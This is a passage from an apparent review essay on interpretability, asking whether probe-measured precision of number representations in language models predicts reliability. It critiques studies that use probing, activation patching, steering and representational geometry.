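Yuchi and colleagues come close to testing whether precision predicts behaviour. They used seven open-weight models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and 11,200 pairs of numbers. Each pair had one number in scientific notation and one in ordinary digits. They trained the probes on 8,000 pairs and kept 1,600 for validation and 1,600 for testing.

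The first kind of probe predicted the logarithm of each number from the numeral's last token. At the best layer of Mistral, chosen on validation data, the median error on artificial prompts was about 2.3% of the number's size. For numbers in real scientific papers, it was 19.06%. Yuchi and colleagues attribute the smaller error to the narrow format of the artificial prompts. A probe trained only on ordinary decimals did much worse on scientific notation (an R² of 0.56), and one trained only on scientific notation did even worse on decimals (0.34).

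The 2.3% median error also can't replace a discrimination threshold, because it exaggerates how finely the probes could separate numbers. If the errors followed a bell curve, an observer with that median error would correctly rank two numbers 10% apart about 98% of the time. But when Yuchi and colleagues compared numbers using the probes' estimates, accuracy was no better than chance for numbers less than about 15% apart. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since the comparisons covered all seven models and Mistral's errors may include a few very large ones.

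The second kind of probe read the last token of the whole question and predicted which number was larger. Yuchi and colleagues compared its accuracy with that of the models' own answers, given after one worked example.

| Model | Probe accuracy | Accuracy of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 98.88% | 70.00% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 97.38% | 64.19% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 95.62% | 57.81% |
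| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 94.81% | 55.06% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 93.50% | 53.44% |
| Llama-2-7B | 98.44% | 50.81% |
| Mistral-7B | 96.44% | 50.00% |

The probes were right 93% to 99% of the time and the models only 50% to 70%. Guessing would give 50%. The comparison isn't quite even, because the probes learned from 8,000 labelled pairs and the models were given only one example. Llama-2 and Mistral almost always chose the second number, and when Yuchi and colleagues reversed the order in the example, Llama-2 always chose the first. More examples helped every model. Some of the gap therefore reflects confusion about the task, though the models' hidden states clearly contained information that they didn't use in their answers.

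For predicting reliability, the differences between models matter more than the gap. Yuchi and colleagues averaged the performance of each model's probes over the first three layers and found that this average correlated strongly with the accuracy of the model's answers. The correlation held for both kinds of probe, even though the early probes performed poorly. Yuchi and colleagues speculate that early representations are more useful because later ones form too late for the model to use.

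The accuracies in the table give a much weaker correlation. Across the seven models, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and answer accuracy is about 0.32. With so few models, it would have to reach about 0.79 to be significant, and a rough 95% interval runs from −0.6 to 0.9. This estimate is therefore too uncertain to support or contradict the strong correlation.

Yuchi and colleagues don't state which layer produced the accuracies in the table. It was probably a late one, because they report that accuracy consistently exceeded 95% only in the higher layers. If so, their evidence suggests that early layers predict the answers better than late ones. This is almost the opposite of the pattern in *NumerosityVLM*, where stronger and weaker models diverged in the late layers.

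However, the weak correlation comes entirely from Llama-2 and Mistral, the two models that chose by position. Among the other five, the order by probe accuracy matches the order by answer accuracy exactly. Excluding models that ignored the numbers is reasonable, but it is another choice made after seeing the results. If the seven models were in random order, there would be some pair whose removal produced a perfect match about 9% of the time. Testing new models, with enough examples in the prompt to remove the position bias, would show whether the match holds.

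The choice of three layers raises the same concern. Yuchi and colleagues give no reason for it, and they could have averaged over one layer, five layers or the middle of the model. They don't report a correction for these alternatives. A permutation test could include one by trying every number of initial layers in each of the 5,040 orders. The early probes may also partly measure the tokenizer, because hidden states in the first few layers mostly reflect the token itself and models split numerals into tokens differently.

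### A signature of knowledge and reasoning

When researchers look for a capability broader than handling numbers, they can find a readable signal that tells them little more than the text of the prompt does. *Do Knowledge- and Reasoning-Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* (Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad, 2026) examined whether internal activity distinguishes questions that test knowledge from questions that test reasoning. The study used five models with 7 to 31 billion parameters and 100 questions from each of 16 subjects in MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. Eight subjects, such as anatomy and world history, counted as knowledge, and eight, such as formal logic and college mathematics, counted as reasoning.

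They tested each probe on subjects that it had not seen in training. This precaution mattered. As a control, they also divided the subjects alphabetically, which should mean nothing to a model. A probe for OLMo scored 0.80 on this meaningless division when questions from every subject appeared in both training and testing, but only 0.57 when they held out whole subjects. (The score is macro-F1, which averages performance over the two groups and is about 0.5 for guessing.)

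Each layer had three places to measure: the update from mixing information between tokens, the update from the feed-forward network, and the complete hidden state. Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad chose the place where the two groups' averages were furthest apart relative to their spread. They then repeated this choice for all 12,870 ways to divide the subjects into two groups of eight. With the real labels, the probes scored 0.78 to 0.81, which was significant in all five models.

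A classifier that used only short sequences of characters from the questions did nearly as well as the internal probes, scoring 0.755. With matched settings, the probes' advantage was just 0.017 to 0.070, and not significant in any model. Chance alone produced an advantage above roughly 0.11 to 0.13 in 5% of the divisions. Most of what the probes detected could therefore have come from the subject matter or style of the questions.

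The chosen location also depended on the benchmark and the selection formula. The same procedure picked layer 1 of the larger Qwen model on MMLU, layer 11 on a harder version of the test, and layer 5 on a mixture of other benchmarks. For Gemma, it picked layers 23, 12 and 14. Only two of the five models had the same location for both versions of MMLU, and none had the same location for all three sets. A second formula, which accounted for correlations between entries of the hidden states, chose a different location every time. Some models had very similar depth profiles on two sets but peaked in different places, so a peak is weak evidence that a capability sits at a particular layer.

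Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad tested how large a difference their method could detect by adding artificial signals to OLMo's activity at one fixed location. A version of their probe that adjusts for the wording of the prompts missed all ten signals at standardised differences (equivalent to d′) of up to 2, and detected five of ten at 4. The full comparison with the prompt text, which included choosing the location, detected none even at 4. The study could therefore have missed moderate differences between knowledge and reasoning. It also covered only sixteen subjects, each of which mixes knowledge with reasoning, and its main analysis read only the last token of the prompt. The study does establish that being able to read a label from a model's activity is too little evidence for a reusable internal measure.

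### A rule to fix in advance

A tester who wants to know whether number precision predicts reliability could adopt the following rule before seeing any reliability scores.

1. Divide each model's layers into thirds by relative depth. The main measurement is the average held-out d′ over the middle third, with the same numbers, sentences and type of probe for every model. The middle is a sensible default because number probes do worst at the two ends.
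2. Test only that measurement at the usual significance level. A single score needs no correction for searching the layers, an approach that *Excess Separability* (2026) uses to detect whether a model saw a benchmark in training.
3. Test the first and last thirds separately, since models may differ most near the input or the output. Shuffle the reliability scores among the models and keep the stronger of the two correlations in every shuffle.
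4. Publish d′ for every layer. If a narrower range seems to predict reliability better, include every range that was tried in the permutation test, and then test the winner on models that played no part in the choice.
5. Repeat the measurement with a second set of numbers. If the best layer moves by more than a tenth of the model's depth, make no claim about a specific layer.
6. Try to predict reliability from the text alone, using features such as how many tokens each model needs for the numerals. Precision has to improve on that prediction as well as on accuracy.

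## Checking that the model uses what was measured

A precise hidden state can predict reliability even if the model never uses it. Suppose models with more training tend to have cleaner number representations and also make fewer mistakes. The d′ for 48 and 50 would then predict reliability across those models, even if they all compare numbers without using those representations. That would make d′ a marker, which only has to predict reliability, whereas a measure of capability should also reflect information the model can act on.

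A marker can fail when developers change how they train models. If fine-tuning makes a model's hidden states more precise but later layers still don't use them, the marker rises while reliability stays the same.

A probe establishes only an association between a model's hidden states and a quantity, as *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) explains. To find out whether the model uses the quantity, researchers have to change the hidden states and see what happens to the answer. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that the wording of roughly half could suggest more than the evidence supported.

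### Precise information that does not reach the answer

In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to count black stones in pictures of a 19 × 19 Go board. The training pictures had at most 49 stones. The model also learned to count up to 99 characters in text, so it had practised writing every number up to 99. On pictures with 50 to 99 stones, it never gave the right number. Many of its wrong answers were 49, the largest number in the training pictures, or small numbers such as 5 and 6.

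A linear probe could still easily find the stones in the hidden states. It was trained on boards with up to 49 stones to judge whether each position held a black stone, and the sum of its judgements matched the true count up to 120. But the researchers did the addition, so the hidden states could mark every stone without containing the total.

A comparison test gives better evidence. The model had to classify a picture of stones and a list of characters as equal or unequal in number. The training pictures for this task again had at most 49 stones, yet the model was right more than 70% of the time on pictures with 50 to 99, where guessing would give 50%. It could therefore use some information about quantities it couldn't name. The score can't be converted into a discrimination threshold, because it depends on how much the numbers in the unequal pairs differed.

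Pang and colleagues also hid the tokens for a few stones from the rest of the model. On boards within the training range, hiding up to three stones almost always lowered the model's count by exactly that number. Hiding five lowered it by exactly five about three-quarters of the time. These hidden states clearly drive the model's count for numbers up to 49, but the experiment didn't cover the larger boards, where the counts were wrong.

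A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-32B, had a similar gap on 6 × 6 boards. Its counts were close to guesses when there were more than eight stones, while the probe's average error stayed below 0.1. Here the evidence that quantity survived in the language layers came only from probes, so it doesn't show that Qwen could use the quantities it failed to name.

In another example, Štefánik and colleagues trained their sinusoidal probes to read the correct result of a calculation from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The model got only 5.9% of divisions right, but a probe at some layer recovered the correct result in 94.4% of its division errors. Probes did the same for 56.8% of subtraction errors and 26.3% of multiplication errors.

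The 94.4% is much less impressive because success at any layer counted. This model has 28 layers, and if 28 independent probes were each right 10% of the time, at least one would be right 95% of the time. That chance would be lower for real layers, which resemble one another, but an observer who didn't already know the answer still couldn't tell which layer had the right answer. A fairer figure would correct for the search over layers.

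The opposite mismatch also occurred. In 26.1% of the multiplications that the model got right, no layer's probe found the result.

### Activation patching

In activation patching, researchers copy a hidden state from one run of a model into another and check whether the answer changes. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, used this method on a vision model that counted 1 to 10 shapes with 100% accuracy. The model has a token for each small square of the picture and an extra "CLS" token that gathers information for the final answer.

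1. Run the model on a picture of shapes A and B. It answers 2.
2. Remove shape B and run the model again. It answers 1.
3. Copy the hidden state for shape A, at one layer, from the first run into the second, and let the remaining layers finish.
4. See whether the answer moves towards 2, then repeat the test at every other layer.

In the middle layers, the patch changed the answer to 2 even though shape A looked the same in both pictures, so the token for A must have carried some information about the total. Yet probes read the total poorly from such tokens at these layers. In the final layers, probes read it with over 90% accuracy, but patching the tokens no longer had any effect. Probes could also read the total from the CLS token with about 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but patching that token changed the answer only in the last layers.

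A researcher who picked the layer with the most accurate probe would therefore have measured the shape tokens after they had stopped affecting the model's count. The information that did affect the count was rough, since with three or four shapes, patching often moved the count in the right direction without restoring the correct total.

*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* used a narrower intervention that changes the hidden states along a single direction. Cacioli took the direction for size from his probe for the logarithm of the number. In 200 comparison questions, he moved the hidden states along it by four different amounts and recorded how much the probability of the answer changed. Specificity is the average change divided by the average change for ten random directions.

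| Model and layer | Average change in probability | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 5 | 0.028 | 4.07 |
| Llama, layer 23 | 0.001 or 0.011 | 1.22 |
| Mistral, layer 13 | 0.011 | 2.85 |
| Mistral, layer 22 | 0.001 | 2.29 |

The logarithmic geometry was strongest at layers 23 and 22. The paper is inconsistent about the effect at layer 23 in Llama, giving 0.001 in its table but 0.011 in its text, compared with 0.009 for random directions. The effect at layer 5 was larger than either value.

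Even at layer 5, the effect was only 2.8 percentage points in a model that answered 78.6% of the questions correctly. The specificity is high partly because random directions had so little effect. The analysis was also exploratory. The preregistered version used plain numerals, which both models compared almost perfectly, and it failed its criterion.

A more serious limitation is that Cacioli tested only one of the many directions that fitted his numbers perfectly. Late layers could also use size in a form that this direction misses. Or the model may have already compared the numbers by layer 23, in which case changing a number there would do nothing, much like patching the shape tokens in the final layers of the counting model. The results suggest that the comparison doesn't happen where the geometry is clearest, but they don't show that the model never uses the late representation.

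Other studies have found similar gaps between what probes can read and what affects the answer. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that probes worked at every layer of the model Chameleon-7B, but interventions mattered mainly around layer 5. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studied two-layer models that process nested brackets. Probes could read how deeply a bracket was nested, but erasing that information had almost no effect. Blocking the one attention link that identified the latest unclosed bracket ruined performance.

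A successful patch shows that the copied state is sufficient to change the answer on the tested prompts. To test whether the model needs that state, researchers use ablation, which removes the state or the part of the model that produces it. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that, without further assumptions, the result of either test does not limit the result of the other. For example, if three parts of a model each carry enough information to determine the answer, patching any one of them can change it, but removing any one may have no effect.

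*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining patching with ablation, new prompts and control patches from unrelated states. It also warns that a patch can create a hidden state unlike any the model normally produces.

Patching one place at a time can also miss interactions, since the effect of one part may depend on what another part is doing. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, tested this in GPT-2 by changing two connected parts together. Changing the earlier part altered the later part's effect by a median of only 2.62% of its typical size. This is reassuring for this pair, though they call the result exploratory.

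### Steering

Steering pushes a hidden state in a chosen direction and can show that the direction controls the output. Joshi and colleagues call such a direction a control handle. It may mix several concepts, and the model may not rely on it without steering.

Štefánik and colleagues steered models towards the sinusoidal pattern that their probe detects. For each whole number from 0 to 999, they constructed an artificial state that the probe would read as that number. They then took calculations that the model had got wrong and moved its hidden state towards the artificial state for the right result:

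new state = α × original state + (1 − α) × artificial state.

This corrected up to 30% of the errors in multiplication and up to 42% in division, depending on the model and layer.

The researchers had to know the right result to choose the artificial state, so the method can't correct a calculation whose answer is unknown. The intervention shows that later layers can turn this pattern into a written answer. But it supplied the correct number as well as a cleaner pattern, so it doesn't show that imprecision caused the original errors. To test the effect of precision alone, researchers could sharpen whatever number the hidden state already held, without supplying the correct one. They could also steer the state towards chosen wrong numbers. If the model then wrote those numbers, that would clearly show that the pattern controls the answer.

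The percentages are also somewhat optimistic, since the researchers reported the best value of α for each combination of layer, operation and probe. Even then, more than half of the errors remained.

Steering is hard to compare between models without a common unit. Wu and colleagues steered models towards concepts such as Paris, using the difference between the average hidden state for sentences about the concept and the average for neutral sentences. With a simple procedure, the effect grew steadily with model size in the Qwen3 family, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, so the ability appeared to emerge as models grew.

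But adding the same vector is a different intervention in each model. If a typical hidden state has a length of 50 in one model and 200 in another, adding a vector of length 10 shifts the first by 20% of its length and the second by only 5%. Residual-norm scaling corrects for this by making the added vector a fixed fraction *c* of the hidden state's length:

*h*′ = *h* + *c*‖*h*‖ (*d* / ‖*d*‖),

where *h* is the hidden state, *d* is the steering direction and ‖ ‖ means length. With *c* set to 0.2, the added vectors would have lengths of 10 and 40. In the Qwen3 models, the uncorrected vectors had ranged from 12% to 27% of the hidden state's length, with no regular relation to model size.

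The apparent rise also depended on the readout metric and the operating point (the layer and strength of steering). The simple procedure measured the probability of a single token and steered every model at the same relative depth and strength. Wu and colleagues instead compared the probability of words about the target with that of words about a control, such as Tokyo, and chose the layer and strength using other concepts. Any one of three corrections, to the units, the readout metric or the operating point, was enough to remove the significant trend.

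With all three corrected, steering still worked at every model size. The effect grew by 0.31 units of log probability for each doubling in size, but the 95% interval ran from −0.11 to 0.73. The study therefore no longer gives evidence of a trend, but five models are too few to rule out a moderate rise.

Steering strength also has to be chosen carefully within a single model. When Wu and colleagues steered a Llama model towards Paris with *c* at 0.2, it wrote a fluent story set near the Eiffel Tower, but at 0.35 it repeated "Parisian" over and over.

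Equal fractions don't guarantee equally strong interventions, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, because one model may be more sensitive to a given direction than another. In experiments with numbers, researchers can use a more natural unit by moving the state for 48 to where the state for 50 usually lies. That shift has the same meaning in every model, however long its hidden states are.

### Training the representation

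Researchers can also train a model to represent something better and see whether its answers improve. Yuchi and colleagues, who had found that early probes correlated with the accuracy of models' answers, did this to test whether the link was causal. They fine-tuned seven models on questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² is larger than 580. One version of each model trained only on producing the answer. The other also had to make its hidden states easier for a probe to classify:

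total loss = answer loss + 0.02 × probe loss.

Ordinary fine-tuning raised average accuracy from 57.33% to 91.61%, and fine-tuning with the probe loss raised it to 94.83%. Six models did better with the added loss, but Llama-3.1-8B fell from 96.44% to 95.81%, a difference of 10 questions out of 1,600 that could easily be chance. About half of the average gain from the added loss came from a single Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which rose from 84.06% to 95.19%.

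Yuchi and colleagues conclude that better knowledge causes better answers. Their experiment is weaker evidence about precision, because the probe had to predict which number was larger, and that was also the answer to the question. The added loss gave the model extra practice at the comparison itself. They also tried a loss that trained hidden states to encode the size of each number. This is much closer to training precision, but it brought no improvement. They suggest the sizes were already so readable that there was little to gain.

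Training changes many parts of a model at once, so the answers could improve for reasons unrelated to the probed information. Yuchi and colleagues note that they did not alter the hidden states directly while the model was answering. A useful control would add a probe loss for something irrelevant to the question, such as whether the first number is even. If that improved the answers as much, little of the benefit would come from representing size.

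### Combining precision with evidence of use

The evidence is strongest if a model's hidden states separate 48 from 50 and its answers change when researchers alter that information. The alteration has to be as fine as the claimed precision. If moving a state from 20 to 80 changes the answer, the model uses size, but perhaps only coarsely. For a finer test, researchers could ask the model whether 48 is larger than 49, then shift the state for 48 to the usual position of 50 and see whether its answer changes. They should shift it only along the direction they used to calculate d′, because copying the whole hidden state for "50" would also copy its digits, and the model may be comparing those.

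If the answer flips, and equally large shifts in control directions don't flip it, the d′ describes information the model acts on in that task. Researchers can then reasonably treat d′ as a measure of capability for such comparisons, but they still need to test other wordings and tasks.

When precise information has no detectable effect on the answer, d′ shouldn't count as a measure of the model's present ability. It could still be a useful marker, and it suggests that the problem is in how the model uses the information, which further training might fix. It is hard to establish that the model doesn't use the information, though. The researchers may have intervened at the wrong layer, after the model had already read the number, or along the wrong direction. Another copy of the information may also have compensated for the change. The task matters too, since the visual counting model could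 compare quantities that it could not name.

A model can also answer correctly when its measured precision is low. The probe may have missed the information, as it must have in many of the correct multiplications, or the model may use a different method, such as comparing digits. In either case, the low d′ is a poor reason to expect errors on that task. To predict failures from a low d′, researchers would need to find questions on which the other method fails and the model has to rely on the imprecise representation.

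## Testing whether precision predicts reliability better than accuracy

Precision is worth measuring alongside accuracy only if the two together predict reliability better than accuracy alone. Researchers have so far tested only parts of the claim that they do, mostly in image classifiers and with internal measures other than d′.

### A fair comparison

A fair test is to predict each model's reliability twice, once from accuracy alone and once from accuracy and precision together, and then compare the errors on models not used to fit either prediction.

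1. Fix one reliability score in advance, such as the share of number questions that a model gets right in all ten wordings.
2. Measure accuracy on different questions, each in a single wording. If both scores came from the same questions, a lucky guess would raise both, and accuracy would look like a better predictor than it is.
3. Measure precision with the layers, token, probe and source of noise chosen in advance.
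4. Set aside one family of models, such as every Llama model. Fit both predictions to the other families, then predict the reliability of the family left out.
5. Repeat this for every family and compare the average squared errors.
6. Estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole families instead of single models.

Suppose predictions from accuracy alone typically miss by 6 percentage points, and predictions from accuracy and precision together miss by 5. Adding precision then reduces the squared error by 1 − 25/36, or about 31%. Adding a useless measure would usually make the held-out predictions slightly worse, because the fit would give it some weight by chance.

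Both predictions should also include model size. Larger models tend to be more accurate and more reliable, and if they are also more precise, the effect of size on reliability could be mistaken for an effect of precision.

Holding out whole model families matters because models from one developer often share training data, a tokenizer and a basic design. If the fit includes an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the predicted reliability of a 14-billion-parameter one will partly reflect what the two models share. In their work on counting capacity, Dai and Fan similarly held out all of a company's models, but 24 models were too few for a clear answer.

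### Partial correlation

Partial correlation is a simpler check that needs no held-out models. It removes from precision and reliability whatever accuracy can predict with a straight line, then correlates what is left. Let *a* be the correlation between accuracy and reliability, *p* the correlation between precision and reliability, and *c* the correlation between accuracy and precision. The partial correlation is

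*r* = (*p* − *ac*) / √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *c*²)).

Suppose that precision correlates with reliability at 0.7, and accuracy correlates with both at 0.8. Then

*r* = (0.7 − 0.64) / √(0.36 × 0.36) = 0.06 / 0.36 ≈ 0.17.

Precision alone explains 49% of the variation in reliability, but precision and accuracy together explain only 1 percentage point more than accuracy alone. Similarly, adding number acuity to inhibition explained only 2 percentage points more of the variation in children's mathematics scores.

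### How many models the test needs

A partial correlation this small is very hard to detect. A standard approximation for the number of models needed is

*n* = ((1.96 + 0.84) / arctanh *r*)² + 3 + *k*,

where *k* is the number of variables held constant. The 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 0.05, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect. For a partial correlation of 0.3 with only accuracy held constant, arctanh *r* is about 0.31 and the test needs about 86 models. For the 0.17 in the example, it needs well over 250.

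A partial correlation would have to be about 0.92 for a test on seven models to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Yuchi and colleagues used seven models when they found that early-layer probes correlated with the accuracy of answers, so their data could hardly have shown whether the probes improved on the predictions of another measure.

The formula also assumes that the models are independent. Suppose that, after allowing for accuracy, the precision of two models from the same family correlates at 0.7, and so does their reliability. With *m* models in each family, *n* models are then worth roughly

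*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × 0.7 × 0.7)

independent ones. For 52 models in families of four, this comes to about 21. Matching 86 independent models would take about 212 models. If the members of a family were identical copies, each family would count once, however many models it had.

### Forecasting transfer in image classifiers

*Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a fair test, although it is about image classifiers. The researchers call their internal measures "markers", by analogy with cholesterol, which doctors used to forecast heart disease before they understood the biology.

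The next-to-last layer of an image classifier turns each picture into a list of numbers. The lists for all the pictures in one category, such as dogs, form a cloud of points. To measure how easily flat boundaries can separate the clouds, Chou and colleagues consider what happens when random projections squeeze the layer into fewer dimensions. The critical dimension *N* is the smallest number of dimensions at which the clouds remain separable at least half the time. They use a theory called GLUE to break it into parts:

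*N* = *PD* / (Ψ(1 + 1/*R*²)).

Here *P* is the number of categories. The effective dimension *D* measures how many directions each cloud spreads in, and the effective radius *R* measures how far it spreads relative to its centre. The utility Ψ runs from 0 to 1 and is low when the network has compressed the clouds without making them much easier to separate. All three give extra weight to the points that matter most for drawing the boundaries. If *R* and Ψ stay the same, halving *D* halves *N*, so clouds with fewer dimensions are easier to separate.

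The first experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten categories. Chou and colleagues trained each network design with two training algorithms, four learning rates, four penalties on large weights and three random starting points. All the networks were more than 99% accurate on their training pictures and 88% to 95% accurate on new pictures from the same categories.

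To measure transfer, they froze each network and trained a new final classifier on pictures from CIFAR-100 or ImageNet, using categories the network had never learned. Networks with nearly identical accuracy on CIFAR-10 could differ greatly on the new categories. CIFAR-10 accuracy correlated only weakly and inconsistently with transfer, while higher *D* and Ψ strongly predicted better transfer across network designs, sizes and training algorithms.

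This comparison somewhat understates how well accuracy predicts transfer, because the accuracy scores span only 7 percentage points, which weakens any correlation. Such a narrow range is still realistic, since developers often have to choose among models with similar scores. However, Chou and colleagues correlated each measure with transfer separately and did not calculate how much adding geometry to accuracy improves the prediction.

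### Two sets of weights for each design

The second experiment applied the same markers to existing models. PyTorch, a software library, offers two sets of trained weights for many image classifiers, and the second set is more accurate on ImageNet. Chou and colleagues took 20 of these classifiers and predicted which set would transfer better to nine other image datasets, including flowers, cars, aircraft and skin lesions. They chose the set with higher *D* and Ψ if both differences exceeded the measurement error, and otherwise made no prediction.

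In one RegNet design, the second set of weights raised ImageNet accuracy from 80.06% to 82.72% but lowered *D* from 10.50 to 8.78. Accuracy on aircraft fell from 41.77% to 28.01%.

Overall, using the markers to choose the better weights was right in 73.02% of comparisons, while choosing the weights with higher ImageNet accuracy was right in 37.22%. But the two percentages come from different sets of comparisons. The first is 92 out of 126, from nine collections and 14 designs (the paper's text gives 15, but its results list 14). The second appears to be 67 out of 180, which would cover all 20 designs.

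The published results allow a comparison on the same 14 designs:

| Designs | Comparisons | Markers right | First weights better | Second weights better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegNet (8) | 72 | 58 | 58 | 14 |
| Vision transformers (3) | 27 | 12 | 12 | 14 |
| MobileNet and ResNet-152 | 18 | 14 | 14 | 4 |
| Wide ResNet | 9 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Total | 126 | 92 | 85 | 40 |

One comparison was a tie. Choosing the more accurate weights would have been right 40 times out of 126, or 32%, so using the same designs makes accuracy look like an even worse predictor.

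But always choosing the first, less accurate set, regardless of geometry, would have been right 85 times, or about 67%. The markers' predictions differed from this rule's for only one design, Wide ResNet, which accounts for their entire lead of seven comparisons.

The training recipe could explain most of the pattern. Most of the second sets of weights came from newer recipes, which often altered the training pictures more heavily or used label smoothing to discourage the network from being completely certain. A new recipe could raise ImageNet accuracy, compress the categories and harm transfer together. The markers would then predict correctly mainly because they reflect the recipe, and the release date of the weights would predict almost as well. The eight RegNet designs may well have gone through the same change of recipe, which would make them closer to one observation than to eight.

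For the vision transformers, by contrast, neither set represents an older recipe. For the first set, the developers trained only a new final classifier on ImageNet, and for the second they trained the whole network. The markers were right in 12 of these 27 comparisons.

Researchers could separate the effect of geometry from that of the recipe by training many networks with the same recipe and testing whether the remaining differences in geometry predict transfer. The CIFAR-10 experiment partly does this, but its learning rates and weight penalties may have affected both geometry and transfer. Chou and colleagues also tried other markers and pairs of markers on the ImageNet designs. Their predictions were correct in 62% to 76% of comparisons, so the least accurate marker or pair did worse than always choosing the first set.

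### When sharper representations are less reliable

The best predictor also depended on the kind of reliability. Chou and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 networks on pictures corrupted by, for example, noise, fog or pixelation. The categories stayed the same, and accuracy on clean pictures was the best predictor, though not in every case. Corrupting a picture, much like rewording a question, leaves the right answer unchanged. Accuracy may therefore be harder to beat at predicting reliability under rewording than at predicting transfer to new tasks.

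The transfer results also show that sharper representations can be less reliable. Compressing a category reduces the variation within it, which tends to raise d′ between that category and others. Yet the networks with the most compressed categories transferred worst. Chou and colleagues suggest that these networks had specialised too much in the features that separate their training categories.

Suppose a model represents every number from 40 to 49 almost identically. The d′ between the forties and the fifties could still be very high, but the model would barely distinguish 41 from 48. To predict reliability on fine comparisons, researchers should therefore measure d′ between close numbers rather than between broad groups.

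More dimensions aren't always better. Untrained networks have very high *D* and transfer poorly, so Chou and colleagues apply their rule only to trained networks with similar accuracy. In *Geometry as a Missing Axis of Representation Quality*, Katende (2025) trained networks to use fewer dimensions and smoother representations. On a breast cancer dataset, this raised accuracy from 81.6% to 89.8% when 5% of the training data was labeled, but lowered it from 83.3% to 81.0% when only 1% (four examples) was labeled. Katende doesn't claim that one setting works best everywhere.

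### Effective dimension and accuracy

Yadav (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, used a simpler version of effective dimension that doesn't require category labels. If λ is the variance of the hidden states along each principal direction, then

*D* = (Σλ)² / Σλ².

Three directions with equal variance give a *D* of 3. If their variances are 4, 1 and 1, *D* is 36/18, or 2.

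Yadav measured this in 52 image classifiers from 13 families. On ImageNet pictures, *D* near the output correlated with accuracy at 0.50. Controlling for the number of parameters raised the correlation to 0.67. This can happen when the number of parameters explains some of the variation in accuracy but has little to do with *D*. For instance, if *D* correlates with accuracy at 0.5, and the number of parameters correlates with accuracy at 0.6 but not with *D*, the partial correlation is 0.5 / 0.8, or about 0.63.

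The association is probably real. Even if the 52 classifiers count as only 21 independent ones, a partial correlation above about 0.44 would be significant. But the study's outcome variable is accuracy itself, so it measures *c* in the earlier formula, not *p*, and can't show whether geometry adds any predictive information beyond accuracy.

Yadav also did not hold out any model families. One analysis ranked the geometric measures by how much they helped a fitted model predict accuracy, but reported no score on unseen classifiers. In an analysis closer to forecasting, Yadav trained 11 networks for 50 passes through CIFAR-10 and found that *D* became a significant predictor of final accuracy by the twentieth pass, before the networks' accuracy during training did. If this holds for more networks, it could help developers decide which training runs to stop.

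The relationship seen in image classifiers reversed in language models. Among eight models related to BERT, an early language model from Google, those with lower *D* tended to be more accurate at judging whether film reviews were positive (correlation −0.96). Applying the rule from image classifiers would have ranked these models in nearly the reverse order of their accuracy.

Yadav then examined 15 text-generating language models, including versions of GPT-2 and Qwen, but did not measure their accuracy. The study reports a correlation of 0.69 between "compression" and "representation quality". Compression is the logarithm of the ratio of *D* at the output to *D* at the first layer, and quality is *D* at the output, so both measures depend on *D* at the output. If the logarithms of the two values of *D* were unrelated and equally variable, this overlap alone would produce a correlation of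 about 0.71.

### Does effective dimension cause accuracy?

Yadav claims to have shown that geometry affects accuracy, not merely that the two are correlated. In one experiment, he added noise to the next-to-last layer of three classifiers. As the noise grew, *D* rose and accuracy fell, with a correlation of −0.94 across 21 measurements.

The noise also destroyed information, which is enough to explain the loss of accuracy. The size of the loss had little to do with *D* alone. In ResNet18, *D* rose from 9.8 to about 229 while accuracy fell by only 1.5 percentage points. In DenseNet121, *D* rose by 666 and accuracy fell by 75.7 points. Accuracy also fell as *D* rose, whereas in the main result the more accurate of the 52 classifiers tended to have higher *D*.

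In the other experiment, Yadav removed the directions with the least variance. Keeping 95% of the variance lowered *D* in ResNet18 from 9.8 to 8.8 and left accuracy almost unchanged. This mainly shows that *D* can change with little effect on accuracy, though Yadav takes it as evidence of causation in the other direction. When he kept only 80% of the variance, *D* fell further and accuracy dropped by about 3 points.

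Effective dimension (*D*) can't determine accuracy by itself. Suppose three directions have equal variance, and an engineer multiplies the activations along one of them by 10 and divides the weights applied to them by 10. The network gives the same answers, but *D* falls from 3 to about 1.04. A convincing experiment would have to change the geometry without adding or removing information, and show that accuracy changed too.

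### Number geometry and counting

*NumerosityVLM* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured number geometry and counting in the same seven image-reading models. The test contains 10,800 artificial pictures of apples, butterflies or human figures, each showing one of 12 quantities from 1 to 100. One set of pictures fixes the size of each object, another fixes the total area, and a third keeps the outline of the group roughly constant. Three more sets remove texture, shape and colour in turn.

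These controls had little effect compared with the choice of model. The largest change was in the three weakest models, which improved from 20% to 32% when the total area stayed fixed. In those pictures each object shrinks as the number of objects rises, so the control seems to have introduced another cue, and the models may have judged number from object size.

The test was multiple choice. Guessing would score about 8%, so there were apparently 12 options, one for each number tested. The two largest were 74 and 100, so a model could do well with fairly coarse precision. Even so, the accuracy of the four strongest models fell from 95% on 1 to 4 objects to 86% on 5 to 20 and 52% on larger numbers.

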